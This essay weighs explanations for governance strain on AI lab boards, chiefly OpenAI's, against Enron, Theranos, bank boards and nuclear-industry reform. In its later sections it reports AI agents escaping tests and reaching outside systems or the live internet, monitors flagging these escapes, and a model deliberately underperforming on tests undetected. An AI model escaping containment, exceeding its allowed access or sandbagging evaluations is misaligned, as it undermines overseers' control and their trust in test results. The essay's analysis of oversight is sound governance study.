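Duty directors and default stops would help more if boards have struggled because they lack good procedures than if they have struggled because the technology frightens people or too much money depends on it. In January 2024, two months after OpenAI's board fired him and took him back, Sam Altman gave two explanations at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*, report that he first blamed the board, which had become too small: "we knew that we didn't have a level of experience we needed." He then said that with each step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets, like, plus 10 crazy points".

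### How to tell the explanations apart

Strain can mean open conflict between a board and its executives, or dangerous events that directors hear about late and fail to stop. The distinction is useful because a board that never asks hard questions will have no conflicts with its executives but may still have many accidents.

If inexperience is the cause, strain should fall as experienced directors join. Evidence that experienced directors made the same mistakes as inexperienced ones would count against this explanation.

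If the stakes are the cause, strain should grow as models become more capable and companies more valuable, and experienced boards should struggle too. An industry that got better at overseeing a terrible hazard would be evidence that inexperience is the cause.

A third possibility is that incentives and legal structure would produce the strain with any people and at much lower stakes. Directors who depend on executives for information and on investors for their seats may give way to them even at a company that sells ordinary household goods. If so, the strain should persist until someone changes who pays and elects the directors, or what competitors are allowed to do.

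All three explanations could be partly true, but their remedies differ a lot. If inexperience is the problem, a company can recruit better directors in a few months, but recruitment cannot make its technology less dangerous.

### Who holds each view

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff blamed the directors' inexperience or a more serious lack of ability, telling them in a letter that "you do not have the competence to oversee OpenAI" (Fortune, 2023). The company has since acted as if it accepted that criticism. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO* describes the appointment of two bankers in July 2026 as part of a continuing effort to strengthen governance after Altman's dismissal.

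Some investors have applied the same reasoning to Altman. According to Mint's *Sam Altman’s side hustles blur the line between OpenAI’s interests and his*, shareholders have privately questioned whether he should lead OpenAI through a stock market listing. They suggested Bret Taylor, the board's chair and a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as a possible successor. Taylor publicly backed Altman.

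Altman also thinks the stakes explain the strain. Businessworld quotes him at Davos as saying that "the stakes, the stress, the level of tension, that's all going to go up". Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, gives a more detailed reason to expect this. He thinks that if developers build superintelligent AI without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it and most people could die. He also says he is encouraged by how seriously his fellow directors take these risks, so his worry does not come from thinking they are careless.

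Former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley blamed profit incentives, the third explanation. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter also blame the structure, but they think OpenAI's directors answered too little to investors. Altman has moved some way towards this view. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, he and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* summarises their complaint that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

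Nearly everyone involved has a reason to prefer their own explanation. Altman looks better if the people who fired him were novices, while the former directors would rather believe that nobody could have succeeded. Comparing these boards with boards outside AI is a useful way to check both explanations.

### What the directors of Enron and Theranos knew

Enron, an American energy company, was the country's seventh largest listed company when it went bankrupt in December 2001. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), which drew on interviews with 13 directors, describes directors with considerable expertise in accounting and complex finance. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the audit committee, was a former accounting professor and dean of Stanford's business school. Lord Wakeham, another committee member, was a chartered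 accountant who chaired a different company's audit committee.

Enron's directors also received clear warnings. At a meeting in London in February 1999, the company's outside auditors gave the audit committee a one-page sheet that rated several of its accounting practices as high risk. A lawyer for one of the auditors later confirmed that they had described some areas as "pushing the limits" or "at the edge". No director objected or asked for a second opinion. The auditors gave similar briefings once or twice a year until 2001. Jaedicke testified that he did not recall hearing the phrase "pushing the limits". He said the auditors usually told directors they were comfortable, even when asked in private.

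In 1999 and 2000 Enron's board voted three times to let the chief financial officer run private funds that did business with the company, an obvious conflict of interest. The board heard that these funds had generated more than $2 billion for Enron in six months, and that annual revenue had jumped from $40 billion to $100 billion. Apparently nobody questioned either figure. In April 2001 directors learned that 64% of Enron's investment portfolio was troubled or performing below expectations. That October they heard about an anonymous employee's warning and an $800 million charge against earnings, yet the directors whom the subcommittee interviewed left the meeting thinking the company was on track.

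The directors told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that managers had lied to them and that a directorship is a "part-time job". The subcommittee accepted that managers had sometimes misled the board, but found that much of what was wrong had never been hidden.

The board's habits were poor. It normally met five times a year, and its committee meetings lasted an hour or two. Directors had routine contact with fewer than a dozen senior managers and did not regularly meet without them. They could recall only two occasions in many years when a director had voted against the majority. Each director also received about $350,000 in cash and shares in 2000, more than twice the national average, and several had other financial ties to the company.

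Enron's directors knew ordinary board practice and didn't follow it, so hiring people who know the practice does not guarantee that they will follow it. Enron also failed without any frightening technology, which fits the explanation based on incentives. But the case can't show that experience is useless. People study Enron because it failed, and many equally distinguished boards have presumably prevented frauds that nobody heard about.

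Theranos, a start-up that promised to run many blood tests on a few drops of blood, had a more famous board, which included two former secretaries of state, George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, and the retired general James Mattis. In 2018 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with fraud. It alleged that the company's own analyser could perform only a small number of tests, and that Theranos ran most patients' tests on machines designed by other manufacturers. Mattis testified at Holmes' criminal trial in 2021 that he had not known about the other machines.

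Most Theranos directors had made their careers in other fields. Someone who had managed a clinical laboratory would probably have asked early on which machine produced which result, but a former secretary of state had less reason to think of it. Directors who did ask would still have faced a founder with voting control, who could replace them. Enron's board did have the relevant knowledge but did not use it.

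### Financial experts on bank boards

Two notorious failures are weak evidence of what experience usually does, and a study of many boards is more useful. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) compares how many of an American bank's independent directors were financial experts with the risks the bank took and how well it performed. An earlier version, summarised in *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2011), covered commercial banks from 2003 to 2008, which includes both the boom and the start of the crisis.

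In the years before the crisis, banks with more financial experts took more risk, measured by both their balance sheets and market prices. They performed slightly better in those years and much worse during the crisis. In a 2010 draft, Minton and colleagues reported that the link between financial expertise and poor performance during the crisis was stronger at larger banks.

Minton and colleagues found that powerful chief executives did not drive the results, which is evidence against the suspicion that reckless chief executives had picked compliant experts to approve their plans. They think the experts supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. If so, these directors used their knowledge of the business on behalf of the shareholders who had elected them. A laboratory's board could use its knowledge in the same way to support releases that are profitable on average but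 occasionally disastrous for everyone else.

German evidence complicates this reading. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 regional cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on their supervisory boards took more risk and performed no better. Cooperative banks belong to their members and have no share price, so pressure from stock market investors is an unlikely cause. Froneberg and colleagues suggest that the entrepreneurs on these boards were overconfident. Directors' past success may therefore prepare them poorly for a rare disaster.

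Neither study proves that the experts caused the risk, since a bank that planned to expand aggressively might have recruited financiers to help. But banks with more financial experts on their boards were not safer, while the earlier research on risk officers found that banks with strong, independent risk functions tended to be somewhat safer. A laboratory would therefore do better to start with a risk function than with experts on its board.

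### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted down. A presidential commission blamed people, training and management more than equipment. The same kind of valve had stuck open eighteen months earlier at another plant, Davis-Besse in Ohio, where operators made a similar mistake without serious damage. Nobody had passed a clear warning to Three Mile Island. OpenAI had much the same problem before the Hugging Face attack, when one team's observations never reached the leaders handling a later outage.

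Within a year the American nuclear industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO sends teams of inspectors, some of them borrowed from other companies, to every plant and gives the results to the owner's chief executive. It also collects reports of near misses and circulates the lessons. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission demanded better training and control rooms, and expanded its programme of permanent on-site inspectors. Over the next two decades serious events became much rarer.

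These arrangements also affected senior executives. In 1987 the regulator shut down Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The following year, severe criticism from INPO helped push out the owner's chairman and president.

This history is the best evidence that the stakes alone don't explain the strain. Reactors were about as dangerous in 1995 as in 1979, but the industry had learned to run them better. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 launches at OpenAI and resigned in October 2026, wants AI laboratories to learn the same way. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* reports that he thinks laboratories should run more like "nuclear-power plants or busy airports", with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a catastrophe. He wants them to hire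 people who have managed such hazards.

But the nuclear industry's incentives changed as well as its skills. A regulator could close a plant, and every company knew that another accident anywhere might end the whole industry. Most electricity companies were also local monopolies that could recover much of the cost of safety through regulated prices and lost no customers by sharing what they had learned. An AI laboratory that pauses may lose customers within weeks, and it has good commercial reasons to keep its methods secret.

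Reactors also change slowly, so a lesson from 1979 was still useful ten years later. Robinson himself says that alignment is unsolved and that current tests can't guarantee a model's behaviour after release, so laboratories would need new science as well as habits borrowed from the nuclear industry. Even the nuclear system missed things. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's lid, after the owner had delayed an inspection.

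### OpenAI's board in 2023 and 2026

OpenAI offers a rough before-and-after comparison, because it replaced nearly all of its directors within three years.

| | November 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of the controlling nonprofit | 6 | 11 |
| OpenAI executives among them | 3 | 1 |
| Current or former heads of large listed companies | None | Taylor, David Vélez and Robin Vince |
| Technical AI researchers | Ilya Sutskever | Zico Kolter and Christiano |
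| OpenAI's latest valuation | $29 billion | $852 billion |
| Main signs of strain | The board fired its chief executive and had to take him back | Agents escaped from tests, safety staff left or lost their jobs, and California sued |

Conflict at the top of OpenAI has clearly fallen. No group of directors is known to have tried to remove Altman again, and Kolter testified that executives had accepted his committee's delays. Supporters of experienced directors would have predicted this, but it would also happen if OpenAI had chosen directors who were unlikely to challenge its chief executive, as Fried and Reiter suspect.

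Altman's outside investments are a better test, because conflicts of interest are familiar to any veteran director. After Altman returned, the new board promised to deal with his conflicts. Mint reported in April 2026 that the problem "never went away". Altman had recently asked OpenAI to lead a funding round for Helion, a nuclear fusion company that was running short of cash. He is one of Helion's largest investors. He had also sought OpenAI's backing for Stoke Space, a rocket company in which he holds shares.

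Listed companies typically bar their top executives from taking large stakes in outside ventures, and pay them in the company's own shares. Altman owns no direct equity in OpenAI, a leftover from its nonprofit days, so his wealth depends on other companies, some of which want OpenAI's business. Experienced directors surely recognise this conflict of interest. If they haven't fixed it, the more likely reasons are the structure they inherited and their reluctance to upset a chief executive whom the largest investors support. They may also have judged that case-by-case approval was enough, which would be defensible if Altman stays out of those decisions.

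Dangerous events have become more serious since 2023, as one would expect if the stakes explain the strain. A chatbot in 2023 could not have broken into another company's systems overnight. Models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorised access to outside systems in 2026, and those companies have very different boards, so a lack of experienced directors at OpenAI can't be the full explanation.

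But events after the Hugging Face incident suggest that much of the failure was avoidable. When OpenAI replayed the recorded activity with its new monitoring, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In September another model reached the live internet during training. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and someone began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

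In the summer, OpenAI had taken weeks to understand what its agents were doing. By September the models were no less capable and the company was under no less pressure, so the improvement must have come mostly from practice and better tools. That favours inexperience as an explanation, although the inexperience was in managing hazards and was mostly among staff below board level. The replay was also an easy test because the engineers already knew what the agents had done, and nobody can count the escapes that the monitors missed.

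Comparing the two boards can't show much more than this, because experience, money and capability all rose together. OpenAI's valuation alone increased about 29 times between the two dates. Outsiders also watch the company more closely than in 2023, so some of the apparent increase in incidents may reflect better reporting. No laboratory has replaced its directors while its models and finances stayed the same, which would be a cleaner test.

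### Which kind of experience would have helped?

People who call a board inexperienced rarely say which kind of experience it lacked. Running a large company, managing hazards and understanding AI are different skills, and each would have helped with different failures.

Someone who had run a large company would have been most useful in November 2023. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal, and that he had not thought to speak to several people his own memo named as witnesses. The directors discussed merging with Anthropic over the weekend after the dismissal, which was late to start considering who would lead the company. An experienced executive would probably have settled these matters before the vote.

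An ordinary nominating committee might have prevented the crisis from taking that form. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that this became feasible only after several directors left and the majority was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Altman admitted at Davos that the company had neglected its shrinking board. If OpenAI had filled the empty seats promptly, new directors could have examined the complaints against him less hastily, though they might have dismissed them.

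Business experience would have helped much less with the Hugging Face incident. A banker who heard in June that staff had investigated an alert and found nothing that needed to be stopped would have had little reason to object. A former nuclear plant manager or airline safety chief would have been more likely to ask who else had seen something similar and who had the authority to restart a test. Boeing's directors failed to ask such questions about the 737 Max.

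OpenAI's board has some of this experience. Paul Nakasone had a military career, Sue Desmond-Hellmann served on a drug company's board, and Robin Vince was a bank's chief risk officer. However, Vince's announced job is to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable, and investors will mainly want him to look at the accounts. If the Safety and Security Committee can't have him as a member, it could at least invite him to a few meetings to design its reporting rules.

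Understanding AI helps directors judge whether to believe a test result. When OpenAI reported that Astra could deliberately do badly on tests without being caught, directors had to know how much of the other evidence this undermined. Kolter and Christiano are well qualified to judge this. When the OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano, it said its governance was stronger with people "prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". But the 2023 board included Sutskever, one of the world's most accomplished AI researchers, and his technical knowledge did not help it when 700 employees threatened to leave.

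More experienced directors could not have removed Microsoft's offer to hire those employees or stopped competitors from releasing models while OpenAI paused its own training in September. A board also cannot recruit someone who has supervised AI systems that do most of a company's research, because nobody has done it before.
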